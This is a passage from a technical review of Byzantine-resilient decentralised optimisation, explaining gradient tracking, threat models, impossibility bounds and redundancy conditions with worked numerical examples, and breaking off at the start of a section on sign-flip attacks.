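# Byzantine-resilient decentralised optimisation with gradient tracking: threat models and how defences are compared

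## How do machines train a model together without a server, and what does gradient tracking add?

In decentralised optimisation, many machines fit one model to data that stay on those machines, with no server to coordinate them. Each machine trains on its own data and exchanges messages with a few neighbours in a network. In federated learning, which is better known, the machines send their locally trained models to a central server, which averages them and returns the result. *A survey on secure decentralized optimization and learning* (Liu, Bastianello and colleagues, 2024) lists several reasons for keeping data on separate machines, including privacy law and the fact that training a very large model on a single machine could take years. (The survey calls the serverless arrangement "distributed" and uses "decentralized" for both.) *On the Convergence of Decentralized Gradient Descent* (Yuan,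 Ling and Yin, 2013) adds that removing the central node balances the network load better. Without a server to compute the average, the machines have to approximate it by exchanging messages.

### The problem and its goal

The network is a graph with n nodes. Each node is an agent, meaning one machine with its own data, its own copy of the model and its own neighbours; an edge joins two agents that can exchange messages. Agent i has a local loss fᵢ(x), which measures how badly a model with parameters x fits agent i's data. If every agent behaves, the natural goal is to find the x that minimises the average loss

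F(x) = (1/n) Σᵢ fᵢ(x).

No agent can evaluate F alone, because no agent has the others' data.

Some agents may be Byzantine: they may send arbitrary messages, chosen to do harm, while all other agents are honest and follow the algorithm. The name goes back to Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982), in *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, who described unreliable computer systems through a story about generals, some of them traitors, who must reach a common decision. With b Byzantine agents in the network, F stops being a sensible target. A Byzantine agent can behave as if it had any loss whatever, and nobody can inspect its data to check. As Liu and colleagues explain, the usual goal is therefore to approximate a minimiser of the honest agents' average loss,

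f_H(x) = (1/(n − b)) Σ fᵢ(x), summed over the honest agents only.

Most of the difficulty arises because the honest agents do not know which of their neighbours belong in that sum. Under the new goal, any useful data the Byzantine agents hold is also lost, even with a perfect defence. Everything below assumes b = 0, so F and f_H are the same function and any error comes from the algorithm itself.

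### Averaging with neighbours

The basic method is decentralised SGD (stochastic gradient descent). In each round an agent averages its neighbours' models with its own, then takes a gradient step on its own data:

xᵢ(t+1) = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ xⱼ(t) − α gᵢ(t).

Here α is the step size and gᵢ(t) is a stochastic gradient, an estimate of the gradient of fᵢ at xᵢ(t) from a random sample of agent i's data. The weight that agent i gives to agent j's model is wᵢⱼ, which is zero when the two are not neighbours. These weights form the mixing matrix W. *On the convergence of decentralized gradient descent with diminishing stepsize, revisited* (2022) credits the version of this method with exact gradients to Nedić and Ozdaglar.

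The choice of W matters more than it may seem. Chen, Michelusi and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Consensus, Optimization, and Learning under Communication Constraints*, describe a common recipe, the Metropolis rule. If dᵢ is the number of neighbours of agent i, then two neighbours i and j give each other the weight

wᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + max{dᵢ, dⱼ}),

and each agent keeps the remaining weight for itself. An agent needs to know only its own number of neighbours and theirs.

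Take three agents in a line, 1–2–3. The middle agent has two neighbours and the end agents have one each, so both edges get weight 1/3:

| | from agent 1 | from agent 2 | from agent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| agent 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| agent 2 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| agent 3 | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

Every row and every column of the matrix sums to one. A non-negative matrix with this property is called doubly stochastic. Suppose the agents hold 0, 3 and 9, whose mean is 4, and only average, without any gradient steps. After one round they hold 1, 4 and 7, and after two rounds they hold 2, 4 and 6. The values get closer together while the mean stays at 4.

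The total stays the same if every column of the weight matrix sums to one. Agent j's value enters the new total once for each agent that gives it weight, so its overall weight in that total is the sum of column j. If every row sums to one, agents that already agree will continue to agree.

An averaging rule can easily lose the column property by accident. If each of the three agents takes the plain average of its own value and its neighbours' values, the rows still sum to one, but the columns sum to 5/6, 4/3 and 5/6 because the middle agent has more neighbours. From the same start, the agents hold 1.5, 4 and 6 after one round, with mean 3.83, and they eventually agree on 27/7, about 3.86, instead of the true mean of 4. A rule that drops or reweights suspicious neighbours can cause the same kind of error.

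Consensus error measures how far the agents' models are from their average, x̄, usually as the sum of squared distances Σᵢ ‖xᵢ − x̄‖². With the Metropolis weights, it falls from 42 to 18 to 8 in the example. How fast it falls depends on the spectral gap of W, which is one minus the second-largest absolute value among its eigenvalues. The line of three has eigenvalues 1, 2/3 and 0, so its gap is 1/3, and in the long run the distances from the average shrink to 2/3 of their size each round. Agents in sparse, stretched-out networks agree more slowly because these networks have small gaps.

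Papers define the gap differently. Some use 1 − λ₂, where λ₂ is the second-largest eigenvalue with its sign kept. Chen and colleagues warn against confusing this quantity with the rate of agreement, and give the example of two agents that swap values at every step. The swap matrix is doubly stochastic with eigenvalues 1 and −1, so 1 − λ₂ equals 2, which would suggest fast agreement, but the two agents never agree.

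### Why decentralised SGD stops in the wrong place

Mixing brings the agents' parameters closer together and gradient steps reduce the loss, but with a constant step size the combination generally does not settle at the minimiser of F. An example with two agents, each with one parameter, is enough to show this.

Let the losses be

f₁(x) = ½x² and f₂(x) = (3/2)(x − 4)².

Agent 1's loss is lowest at x = 0 and agent 2's at x = 4. Their gradients are x and 3(x − 4), and the average gradient is zero at x* = 3, the model that the two should find. The Metropolis rule gives every weight the value 1/2, so one round of mixing produces perfect agreement and the results that follow cannot be due to a poor network. The gradients are exact, which also rules out sampling noise, and α = 1/6.

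If both agents start at the optimum, x = 3, mixing leaves them there. Agent 1 then computes its own gradient, 3, and moves to 2.5, while agent 2 computes −3 and moves to 3.5. The optimum is not a fixed point of the algorithm, because each agent applies only its own gradient and the two gradients cancel only when averaged.

A resting point has to satisfy x₁ = m − αx₁ and x₂ = m − 3α(x₂ − 4), where m is the average of x₁ and x₂. Adding the two equations gives x₁ + 3(x₂ − 4) = 0, and subtracting them then gives x₂ = (1 + 2α)x₁. Hence

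x₁ = 6/(2 + 3α), which is 2.4 at α = 1/6, and x₂ = 3.2.

The agents stop 0.8 apart, and their average is 2.8 instead of 3. If the two losses had the same curvature, the average would be right and only the individual models would be wrong. The error of the average is 3α/(2 + 3α), so halving the step α to 1/12 reduces it from 0.20 to 0.11, and a step of 1/60 reduces it to 0.024. Yuan and colleagues proved that, for strongly convex losses in general, the models converge quickly at first, until they reach a neighbourhood of the minimiser whose radius is proportional to α.

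Three definitions are needed to say how large that neighbourhood is.

A loss fᵢ is L-smooth if the change in its gradient between any two models x and z is at most L times the distance between them: ‖∇fᵢ(x) − ∇fᵢ(z)‖ ≤ L‖x − z‖. In the example, L = 3.

A loss is μ-strongly convex if it curves upward at least as much as a parabola with curvature μ > 0, that is, if f(z) ≥ f(x) + ∇f(x)ᵀ(z − x) + (μ/2)‖z − x‖² for all x and z. Such a loss has a single minimiser. In the example, μ = 1, set by the flatter of the two local losses, and the condition number κ = L/μ is 3.

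Heterogeneity is the extent to which honest agents' data, and so their gradients, differ. Chen and colleagues measure it at the optimum, as the average of ‖∇fᵢ(x*)‖² over the agents. For two agents whose gradients there are 3 and −3, the average is 9. *Convergence of Byzantine-Resilient Gradient Tracking via Probabilistic Edge Dropout* (Dezhboro, Maleki and colleagues, 2026) uses the sum instead, which is 18 for the same agents. With a hundred agents the two measures differ by a factor of a hundred, so constants from different papers cannot be compared without checking which measure each paper uses.

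For exact gradients and a small enough constant step, Chen and colleagues give a bound on the average squared distance from x* that remains in the long run:

8α²κ² × heterogeneity / (1 − λ₂)².

For the example, the bound is 18, while the true value is (0.6² + 0.2²)/2 = 0.20. The bound shows what makes the error grow but greatly overestimates its size, which is common for results of this kind. *Unified Analysis of Decentralized Gradient Descent* (2025) lists much the same causes: the step size, the condition number, a factor for the network and method, and heterogeneity. If all agents' losses have the same minimiser, every gradient is zero there and the bias disappears.

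The bias does not depend on strong convexity, which the losses of neural networks lack. *On Nonconvex Decentralized Gradient Descent* (2016) finds that, with a fixed step, the limit is not even a stationary point of the original problem (a point where the average gradient is zero).

An old remedy is to shrink the step size over time, for instance in proportion to 1/t. The models then converge to x*, but slowly. Chen and colleagues give a squared error of order 1/t² with exact gradients and 1/t with noisy ones. With a constant step, the error would instead shrink by a fixed factor every round until it reached the floor.

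### Gradient tracking

Gradient tracking keeps the constant step and changes the direction in which the agents move. Each agent holds a second vector yᵢ, its tracker, which is a running estimate of the network's average gradient. The agents exchange trackers as well as models:

xᵢ(t+1) = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ xⱼ(t) − α yᵢ(t)

yᵢ(t+1) = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ yⱼ(t) + gᵢ(t+1) − gᵢ(t)

with yᵢ(0) = gᵢ(0) at the start. The first line is decentralised SGD with the tracker in place of the agent's own gradient. The second averages the neighbours' trackers and then adds whatever has changed in the agent's own gradient since the last round. Liu and colleagues present this as a case of dynamic average consensus, a family of protocols for following the average of quantities that keep moving. Ordinary averaging handles only fixed quantities, and the gradients change every time the models do.

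The method works because of an invariant: at every round, the average tracker equals the average gradient. To derive it, write ȳ and ḡ for the two averages and average the second update over all agents. Since W is doubly stochastic, mixing leaves the mean of the trackers alone, and

ȳ(t+1) = ȳ(t) + ḡ(t+1) − ḡ(t).

Grouping the terms by round gives ȳ(t+1) − ḡ(t+1) = ȳ(t) − ḡ(t), so the difference is the same in every round. It is always zero because each agent's tracker starts as that agent's own gradient. Berahas, Bollapragada and Gupta (2023), in *A Flexible Gradient Tracking Algorithmic Framework for Decentralized Optimization*, get the same result by summing the updates from round 0 to round t, which cancels the intermediate gradients.

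To see why gradient tracking removes the bias when gradients are exact, suppose the algorithm has reached a fixed point. The gradients no longer change, so the second update reduces to y = Wy. In a connected network with a positive spectral gap, this means all the trackers are identical. Averaging the first update shows that the common tracker must be zero, since otherwise the average model would still be moving. The first update then reduces to x = Wx, so the models are identical too. By the invariant, the average gradient at this shared model is zero, so if F is strongly convex, the shared model must be x*.

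The two agents from before, both started at zero with α = 1/6, give these values:

| Round | Decentralised gradient descent: x₁, x₂ | Gradient tracking: x₁, x₂ | Average tracker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | −6 |
| 1 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | −3 |
| 2 | 1, 2 | 2, 1 | −3.5 |
| 3 | 1.33, 2.50 | 1.67, 2.50 | −1.42 |
| 4 | 1.69, 2.67 | 2.72, 1.92 | −1.76 |
| 10 | 2.32, 3.14 | 3.04, 2.85 | −0.21 |
| 20 | 2.40, 3.20 | 3.01, 2.99 | −0.01 |

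The invariant holds in round 2, when the models are 2 and 1. The gradients are 2 and −9 and the trackers are −1 and −6, so both pairs average −3.5. By round 20 the first method has settled at 2.4 and 3.2, while both agents in the second are within about 0.01 of the right answer and still getting closer.

In this example, gradient tracking improves only where the models end up. It is no faster than plain decentralised gradient descent, and its path is bumpier. It also diverges at a smaller step size, once α exceeds about 0.23, compared with about 0.42 for the plain method.

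Gradient tracking has several versions, which Berahas and colleagues sort by what the agents mix. The version above, known as DIGing, mixes the models and the old trackers; SONATA also mixes the tracker term in the model update; ATC-DIGing mixes the gradient correction too. All of them use doubly stochastic matrices, so the invariant holds in each. Their admissible step sizes and convergence rates differ, so a comparison should name the version used.

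With stochastic gradients, the invariant holds for the sampled gradients, whose average fluctuates around the true one. Chen and colleagues bound the long-run error of decentralised SGD by two terms, 2ασ²/μ for gradient noise of variance σ² and 2α²κ² × heterogeneity / (1 − λ₂)² for the bias. Tracking addresses the bias term but not the noise term. The bias term shrinks with α² and the noise term only with α, so the bias matters less at smaller steps. For the two agents with σ² = 1, the bias bound is more than ten times the noise bound at α = 1/6, and the two are about equal at α = 0.01. An experiment with small steps or similar data may therefore find little difference between the methods, which would not be evidence against tracking.

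Gradient tracking also has a theoretical advantage. In *High-Probability Convergence in Decentralized Stochastic Optimization with Gradient Tracking*, Armacki, Cai and Sayed (2026) note that existing guarantees for decentralised SGD on non-convex losses require an explicit limit on heterogeneity, while their guarantees for gradient tracking do not.

### What tracking costs

Gradient tracking doubles the data sent per round, because each agent sends its neighbours a tracker as long as the model along with the model itself. For a model of a million parameters at four bytes each, a message grows from 4 to 8 megabytes. Gradient tracking therefore looks better when methods are compared by rounds than by bytes sent. Each agent must also store its tracker and its previous gradient.

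It is less clear whether tracking also copes worse with badly connected networks. Armacki and colleagues compare transient times, the number of rounds before the effect of the network fades and the method performs like one with a server. Analyses of gradient tracking alone give longer transients than the best analyses of decentralised SGD, but a unified analysis of several methods gives a considerably shorter transient for tracking. Part of the apparent gap is therefore probably due to the proofs rather than to tracking itself.

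The updates do not restore the invariant once an error breaks it. Suppose agent 1 in the example starts with a tracker that is too large by 1 and no further errors occur. The average tracker then exceeds the average gradient by 0.5 in every later round, a gap called the tracking drift. The algorithm still converges with both trackers at zero, but the average gradient there is −0.5, so the agents agree on 2.75 instead of 3. Liu and colleagues note that gradient tracking is generally not robust to communication errors, including those from rounding messages to save bandwidth, and needs design changes to handle them. A Byzantine agent can introduce such errors deliberately in every round, and Dezhboro and colleagues show that under the standard update these errors accumulate in the drift.

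## What must a threat model specify, and how much attack can any method tolerate?

A threat model specifies what an attacker can do: how many agents it controls, where they are in the network, what they know and what they can falsify. Each guarantee holds only under its own threat model, so two methods described as Byzantine-resilient may defend against different attackers. Some limits apply to every method and help in judging which guarantees are believable.

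Calling an agent "Byzantine" is already a strong assumption. Yang, Gang and Bajwa (2019), in *Adversary-resilient Distributed and Decentralized Statistical Inference and Machine Learning*, contrast Byzantine faults with crash faults, in which a machine works correctly until it stops and then sends nothing. A Byzantine agent instead keeps sending harmful messages. The term still leaves several parts of the threat model unspecified.

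### How many attackers are there, and where?

The simplest count is the total number b of Byzantine agents in the network. Zhai, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Byzantine-Resilient Multi-Agent Distributed Exact Optimization with Less Data*, use it under the name "f-total". It suits a network in which every agent hears every other. In a sparse network, only an honest agent's own neighbours can mislead it directly. Kuwaranancharoen and Sundaram (2023), in *On the Geometric Convergence of Byzantine-Resilient Distributed Optimization Algorithms*, therefore use the F-local model, in which each honest agent has at most F Byzantine neighbours. (F is a number of agents here, not the average loss.)

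An F-local limit can allow far more than F attackers in total. In a ring of 99 agents where every third agent is Byzantine, each honest agent has one Byzantine neighbour, so F = 1. But 33 agents are Byzantine, and they cut the honest agents into isolated pairs. No algorithm can make the pairs agree with one another unless the Byzantine agents pass messages between them.

The Byzantine weight, the total mixing weight that an honest agent gives to its Byzantine neighbours, is a finer measure. Suppose an honest agent has two neighbours, one of them Byzantine. Under the Metropolis rule, the Byzantine neighbour gets weight 1/3 if it has two neighbours, but only 1/10 if it has nine. The F-local count is one in both cases. A Byzantine agent could gain weight by understating its number of neighbours, but it could not get more than 1/3 here because the rule uses the larger of the two agents' neighbour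 counts. *Unified Breakdown Analysis for Byzantine Robust Gossip* (Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx, 2025) limits this weight instead of the number of attackers.

The same network can be safe or unsafe depending on which agents are Byzantine. In a line of three agents, 1–2–3, agents 1 and 2 can still exchange messages if agent 3 is Byzantine, but if agent 2 is Byzantine, every message between agents 1 and 3 passes through it. A threat model should therefore specify whether the attacker chooses its positions or gets them at random, since random placement is usually much milder.

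### What do the attackers know?

Most theoretical work assumes a worst-case attacker. Kuwaranancharoen and Sundaram let Byzantine agents know the whole network, the honest agents' losses, the algorithm, and every agent's current and past values. Byzantine agents may also coordinate, and each may send different values to different neighbours. Coordination helps them because several agents sending the same false value can look like a group in agreement, while a single agent sending it would look like an outlier.

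Even an attacker that knows everything that has happened, including past random choices, usually cannot foresee future ones. Dezhboro and colleagues call such Byzantine agents "omniscient but not prescient". In each round of their method, the honest agents compute their stochastic gradients before all agents exchange messages, so the attackers can take those gradients into account. After the exchange, the method randomly chooses which links to ignore. The honest agents then update their models, draw new data samples and update their trackers. The attackers must therefore send their messages without knowing which links will be ignored or which samples will be drawn.

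The proofs need this because they rely on gradient noise averaging out. Let e be the error that a Byzantine message causes, and let ν be the noise in an honest agent's next gradient, with mean zero and variance σ². The expected squared size of the two together is

E‖e + ν‖² = E‖e‖² + σ² + 2E⟨e, ν⟩.

If the attacker has to choose e before the sample exists, the last term is zero. An attacker that could see ν first could always push in the same direction as the noise, which would raise the total from 2 to 4 when both errors have size 1. The attackers do see the current round's noise, so Dezhboro and colleagues must keep the last term for that noise and use a worst-case bound on it.

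Their formal assumption covers only the data samples, and they state that the analysis needs nothing more. In practice, the coin flips may be harder to keep secret. Both ends of a link must get the same result, so Dezhboro and colleagues have the two agents share a random seed. A Byzantine agent would hold the seed for each of its links and might be able to predict the flips. It could then send harmful messages only when the link will be open, and harmless ones otherwise to keep its neighbour's trust.

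### What can the attackers falsify?

In decentralised SGD, a Byzantine agent can corrupt only the model it sends. With gradient tracking, it can also corrupt the tracker. Suppose the agent adds an error of 1 to its message, its neighbour gives that message weight 1/3, and the step size α is 1/6. An error in the model moves the neighbour's model by 1/3 in the same round. An error in the tracker enters the neighbour's tracker first and moves its model by only 1/18, one round later. But the tracker error stays in the tracking drift and keeps moving models in later rounds.

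A threat model for gradient tracking has to say whether the attacker corrupts models, trackers or both. A defence that checks only the models could miss a tracker attack until it had changed the models. Dezhboro and colleagues consider attackers that misbehave in one channel and look normal in the other, and they judge each neighbour on both. Zhai and colleagues also use two channels, but their agents exchange models and current gradients instead of models and trackers. A false gradient does not stay in the system as a false tracker does, because the next gradient replaces it.

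Some threat models give the attacker less than full control over an agent's messages. In *Secure Distributed Optimization Under Gradient Attacks* (Yu and Kar, 2022), attacked agents receive arbitrary false gradients but otherwise follow the algorithm. This could happen if someone planted malicious data on a machine without taking over its software. Yu and Kar admit that this attacker is weaker than a Byzantine one but consider it more practical, because cryptographic protocols can test whether an agent follows the algorithm, while checking its data is harder.

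CLIP-VRG has each agent average its gradients over time and shorten the result if its length exceeds a threshold. An attacked agent does this to its own false gradient before sending anything, which a Byzantine agent need not do, so the guarantee does not cover Byzantine agents. In return for this weaker threat model, the guarantee holds on any connected network, wherever the attacked agents are.

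If the honest losses share a minimiser, CLIP-VRG converges to it exactly as long as the attacked fraction ρ of all agents satisfies

ρ < 1/(1 + κ).

Here, the μ in the condition number κ is that of the honest agents' average loss. The limit is one half when κ = 1, a quarter when κ = 3 and about 1% when κ = 100.

A rough calculation explains the formula. Let D be the distance from the minimiser x*. Each honest gradient is zero at x*, so at distance D its length is at most LD. The threshold has to be about LD to let these gradients through, which allows the attacked agents a combined push of up to ρLD. The honest agents pull back with at least (1 − ρ)μD. Their pull is stronger than the push if (1 − ρ)μ > ρL, which rearranges to the limit above.

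Yu and Kar show that the limit is tight with an example in which half the agents have the loss x² and half have (x − 1)², so no method can tell which half is under attack. Their example covers only κ = 1, but a similar one works for larger κ. Suppose a model has two parameters, u and v, and nine honest agents, six with loss u²/2 and three with loss v²/2. The honest average has curvature 2/3 in u and 1/3 in v, so κ = 3 and the limit is a quarter. Three attacked agents, exactly a quarter of the new total of twelve, then join and behave as if their loss were (v − 1)²/2. Three agents' losses now favour v = 0 and three favour v = 1. With only two attacked agents, the honest agents would be in the majority among those whose losses depend on v. A large κ can thus mean that few honest agents have losses that depend on some direction, which makes them easy to outnumber.

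Data poisoning restricts the attacker further. In *Decentralized Optimization Resilient Against Local Data Poisoning Attacks* (Mao, Data and colleagues, 2024), the attacker knows the whole system and replaces some agents' losses before training starts. It cannot change them afterwards, and the attacked agents follow the algorithm correctly. Mao and colleagues require attacked neighbours to hold less than half of the weight at every agent, and any two agents' gradients at the same model to differ by at most a fixed amount. Their method then gets within a distance of the minimiser that is proportional to the attacked fraction and to the square root of the number of parameters.

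A Byzantine agent can imitate a poisoned one by inventing a loss and using it in every round. It can also invent a new gradient each round or send different values to different neighbours. A defence that works against b Byzantine agents will therefore also work against b poisoned ones, but the reverse does not follow.

### Why is a connected network not enough?

If honest agents can reach each other only through attackers, they cannot be sure of agreeing, so the honest part of the network has to be connected. Many defences need stronger connectivity than this because they ignore outlying messages, which can include honest ones.

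Suppose a network has two groups of five agents, where each agent is linked to every other agent in its group and to one partner in the other group. The network is well connected by the usual measure, since splitting it requires removing five agents. The first group holds the value 0, the second holds 4, and every agent guards against one attacker by discarding the largest and smallest values it receives. An agent in the first group receives 0, 0, 0, 0 and 4, discards the 4 and one of the zeros, and stays at 0. Agents in the second group stay at 4 for the same reason, so the two groups never agree, even with no attacker present.

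Kuwaranancharoen and Sundaram use a condition that rules out such networks. A graph is r-robust if, for any two non-overlapping groups of agents, at least one group contains an agent with r or more neighbours outside its own group. The network above is 1-robust but not 2-robust, because no agent in either group of five has more than one neighbour outside it. An agent that discards extreme values needs enough outside neighbours that it still keeps some of their messages.

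### When can honest agents not tell who is lying?

Three agents are connected in a triangle. Agents 1 and 2 are honest and hold the values 0 and 6, and agent 3 is Byzantine. The honest agents must compute the average of their own values, which is 3. This is equivalent to minimising the average of their losses, ½x² and ½(x − 6)², which has its minimum at x = 3.

Agent 3 sends 0 to agent 1 and 6 to agent 2. Agent 1 now holds 0 and has received 6 from agent 2 and 0 from agent 3. It knows that one of the others may be lying, which leaves two possibilities:

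- Agent 2 is lying. The honest agents are then 1 and 3, both hold 0, and agent 1 should stay where it is.
- Agent 3 is lying. The honest agents are then 1 and 2, and agent 1 should move towards 3.

Agent 1 receives the same messages in both cases, so it has to do the same thing in both. Suppose a method is guaranteed to bring the honest agents closer to their true average, or to leave them where they are if they already agree. In the first case they already agree, so agent 1 must not move in either case. For the same reason, agent 2 must stay at 6. Neither honest agent gets closer to 3, so no method can meet this guarantee.

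Asking agent 2 what it received from agent 3 does not help agent 1, because agent 2 would answer 6 whether it was honest or lying. Digital signatures would help, because the honest agents could compare two contradictory messages that both carry agent 3's signature.

The attack also depends on agent 3 sending different values to its two neighbours. If it had to send both the same value, a simple rule would work: an agent moves halfway to the nearer of the two values it receives if both are above or both below its own, and otherwise stays put. If agent 3 sends 0 to both, agent 1 stays at 0 and agent 2 moves to 3. The sum of squared errors falls from 18 to 9, and this sum falls by at least half whatever common value agent 3 chooses. A threat model must therefore specify whether attackers can send different values to different neighbours, because that decides whether this triangle can be defended.

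### How much Byzantine weight can a network tolerate?

Gaucher and colleagues extend the triangle argument to larger networks. Their bound uses the algebraic connectivity of the honest agents' part of the network, written μ₂ (unrelated to the strong convexity constant μ). This is the second-smallest eigenvalue of the Laplacian matrix of the network without the Byzantine agents and their links. Each diagonal entry of the matrix is an honest agent's total link weight to other honest agents, and the off-diagonal entries are −wᵢⱼ. μ₂ is zero if the honest agents are disconnected, and small if they form groups with few links between them. With all link weights equal to 1, ten agents all linked to each other have μ₂ = 10, while the two groups of five have μ₂ = 2.

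Let ω be the largest Byzantine weight of any honest agent. Gaucher and colleagues prove that no algorithm can guarantee an improvement on every network with given values of ω and μ₂ if

2ω ≥ μ₂.

Improvement here means that the honest agents' average squared distance from their initial mean gets smaller. In the triangle with link weights of 1, ω = 1 and μ₂ = 2, so it is exactly at the limit.

The proof replaces each corner of the triangle with a group of m agents. Each agent is linked to its whole group and to k agents in each of the other two groups, and one entire group is Byzantine. Each honest agent then has k Byzantine neighbours, so ω = k. If every agent in one honest group has the value +1 and every agent in the other has −1, links within a group contribute nothing, and each of an agent's k links to the other honest group contributes a difference of 2. The Laplacian therefore multiplies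 these values by 2k. Gaucher and colleagues check that no other non-zero eigenvalue is smaller, so μ₂ = 2k = 2ω.

The attack is the same as before. Every agent in one honest group holds 0, every agent in the other holds 6, and the Byzantine group sends each honest agent that agent's own value. No honest agent can tell which of the other two groups is lying, so none can safely move. This is true however large the groups are. With m = 100 and k = 1, each honest agent has 100 honest neighbours and one Byzantine neighbour, yet no method can guarantee an improvement. The number of honest neighbours is therefore a poor measure of safety if most of them belong to the same tight group.

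In a fully connected network with equal weights, the condition for avoiding the limit becomes n − b > 2b, so fewer than a third of the agents may be Byzantine. Yang and colleagues explain that Lamport and colleagues found the same threshold for the Byzantine generals problem, where two loyal generals cannot protect themselves against one traitor.

The bound means that a guarantee stated only in terms of ω and μ₂ cannot cover 2ω ≥ μ₂, because the guarantee would fail on some network with those values. A method might still work on a particular network in that range if the network's other properties allow more attackers.

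Practical methods do not reach the limit yet. The best practical rule in Gaucher and colleagues' paper needs 4ω < μ₂, which allows just under a fifth of the agents to be Byzantine in a fully connected network. Another version reaches the limit but needs to know which agents are Byzantine, so it is not usable in practice. It is not known whether a usable rule can close the gap. Gaucher and colleagues' practical rule is still a large improvement on an earlier method by Wu and colleagues, for which the tolerated fraction shrinks as the network grows and is only about 1% with 100 honest agents.

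How much attack a method can tolerate also depends on what counts as success. An older version of the problem requires the agents to agree on a point in the convex hull of their initial values. Gaucher and colleagues cite a result by Vaidya that, for iterative methods, the number of agents needed for this grows in proportion to the number of parameters. With one Byzantine agent and a million parameters, such a method would need more than a million agents. Requiring only a smaller average error avoids this.

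### Why does unequal data leave an error?

Even a fully connected network with few attackers cannot always find the right model. Suppose one of four agents is Byzantine and the losses have the form ½(x − c)². Agents 1 and 2 are honest, with c = 0 and c = 2, while agent 3 behaves as if c = 4 and agent 4 as if c = −2. The minimiser of the honest agents' average loss is (0 + 2 + 4)/3 = 2 if agent 4 is Byzantine, and (0 + 2 − 2)/3 = 0 if agent 3 is. The messages are the same in both cases, so whatever model the agents settle on is wrong by at least 1 in one of them.

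Three honest agents against one attacker are enough to avoid the network limit, but some error is unavoidable. Signatures would not remove it, because the attacker sends every agent the same information and looks like an honest agent with unusual data. The error comes from heterogeneity, since it would be ten times smaller if all the values of c were ten times closer together.

One solution is to assume that the honest losses overlap enough to make such stories detectable. According to *A Survey on Fault-tolerance in Distributed Optimization and Machine Learning* (2021), Gupta and Vaidya introduced a condition called 2f-redundancy, where f is the number of Byzantine agents, written b here. It requires the summed loss of any n − 2b or more honest agents to have the same minimisers as the summed loss of all the honest agents. The condition fails in the example, where n − 2b = 2, because agents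 1 and 2 on their own would choose x = 1, while all three honest agents would choose 2 or 0.

The number n − 2b comes from the same kind of argument. For any n − 2b honest agents, the other 2b agents can be divided into two sets of b. Either set could be the Byzantine one, so the answer must be correct whichever set joins the honest agents. *Approximate Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Distributed Optimization* (2021) reports that exact recovery is possible if and only if the condition holds, and *Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Decentralized Optimization under Minimal Redundancy* (2020) confirms that the condition is also necessary without a server.

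*Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Federated Local SGD under 2f-Redundancy* (2021) notes that redundancy holds trivially if all agents draw data from the same distribution. It can also hold with unequal data, provided that any n − 2b honest agents have enough information to solve the problem by themselves. This is plausible for sensors that observe the same object from different angles, but much less so for hospitals with different patients. Real datasets are also finite and noisy, so even agents with the same distribution will usually have slightly different minimisers. *Approximate Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Distributed Optimization* therefore replaces exact recovery with an approximate goal. As Liu and colleagues explain, if the minimisers may differ by up to ε, a deterministic algorithm can at best guarantee a result within some distance of the right answer, and that distance depends on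 ε.

Redundancy makes exact recovery possible in principle, but a practical method may still ask for a lot. Zhai and colleagues achieve it without a fully connected network, provided that each honest agent has more than

3b + 1 + (1 − 1/(κ√d))n

neighbours, where d is the number of parameters. With one parameter and κ = 1 this is just 3b + 1. With a million parameters, each agent has to hear from more than 99.9% of the network, and even with κ = 1 and one attacker the condition cannot hold with fewer than about 5,000 agents.

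Without redundancy, the error bounds depend directly on heterogeneity. For a robust version of decentralised SGD, Gaucher and colleagues bound the squared gradient that remains after many rounds. The part of the bound due to sampling noise vanishes with training, but a part proportional to ζ² persists and grows as the Byzantine weight approaches the tolerated maximum. Here ζ² limits how far the honest agents' gradients may differ on average at any model.

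Gradient tracking removes the error caused by unequal data when there are no attackers, but some of that error must return when there are, because tracking is no better than other methods at telling a Byzantine agent from an honest one with unusual data. Dezhboro and colleagues prove that if the honest agents have completely cut off every Byzantine agent, the error depends only on gradient noise. In the four-agent example, however, the honest agents could not know whom to cut off.

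### How do the main threat models compare?

Dezhboro and colleagues call their limit on Byzantine weight the natural analogue of the limits in other papers, including Yu and Kar's. The comparison is loose, because Yu and Kar count agents that still follow the algorithm. The table lists each paper's assumptions; "no limit" means the falsified values may be arbitrary.

| Paper | What attackers falsify | What they know | Limit on attackers | Other main conditions | Guarantee |
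|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaucher and colleagues | Models, with different values for different neighbours | Everything; may collude | Byzantine weight below μ₂/4 for the practical rule | Smooth losses, limited heterogeneity | Small gradient, with an error from heterogeneity |
| Kuwaranancharoen and Sundaram | Any message, with different values for different neighbours | Everything up to now; may collude | At most F Byzantine neighbours | Robust graph, strongly convex losses | Neighbourhood of the minimiser |
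| Zhai and colleagues | Models and gradients | No limit | At most b in total | Redundant losses, very many neighbours | Exact minimiser |
| Dezhboro and colleagues | Models and trackers | Everything up to now, but no future random choices | Limited Byzantine weight, unless cut off completely | Strongly convex average loss, symmetric weights | Neighbourhood of the minimiser |
| Yu and Kar | Own gradients only | No limit | Fraction below 1/(1 + κ) | Connected graph, shared minimiser | Exact minimiser |
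| Mao and colleagues | Own losses only, before training | Everything | Attacked weight below 1/2 | Connected graph, limited gradient differences | Neighbourhood of the minimiser |

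## How do sign-flip, inner-product and stealth attacks choose their messages?

A proof that allows arbitrary messages covers every attack, but an experiment can only test particular ones. Most experiments use a few attacks with standard names, and the same name can refer to quite different formulas. Schroth, Vlaski and Zoubir (2024), in *Sensitivity Curve Maximization*, sort attacks by the information they use. The simplest need little information about the honest agents. Others use the honest messages, and tailored attacks exploit one defence but often fail against others.

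Many of these attacks come from work on systems where each machine sends its gradient to a server. Their formulas are therefore written for gradients, and an attacker in a decentralised network has to adapt them to models and trackers.

Dezhboro and colleagues, for example, run their experiments on a network of 20 agents, four of them Byzantine. Every agent has four neighbours, so it combines five messages, counting its own. If the attackers' positions are random, about 35% of honest agents have no Byzantine neighbour, 47% have one, 16% have two and 2% have more. In general, let an agent combine m messages, a of them Byzantine, and let h̄ be the mean of the honest ones.

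### Sign-flip

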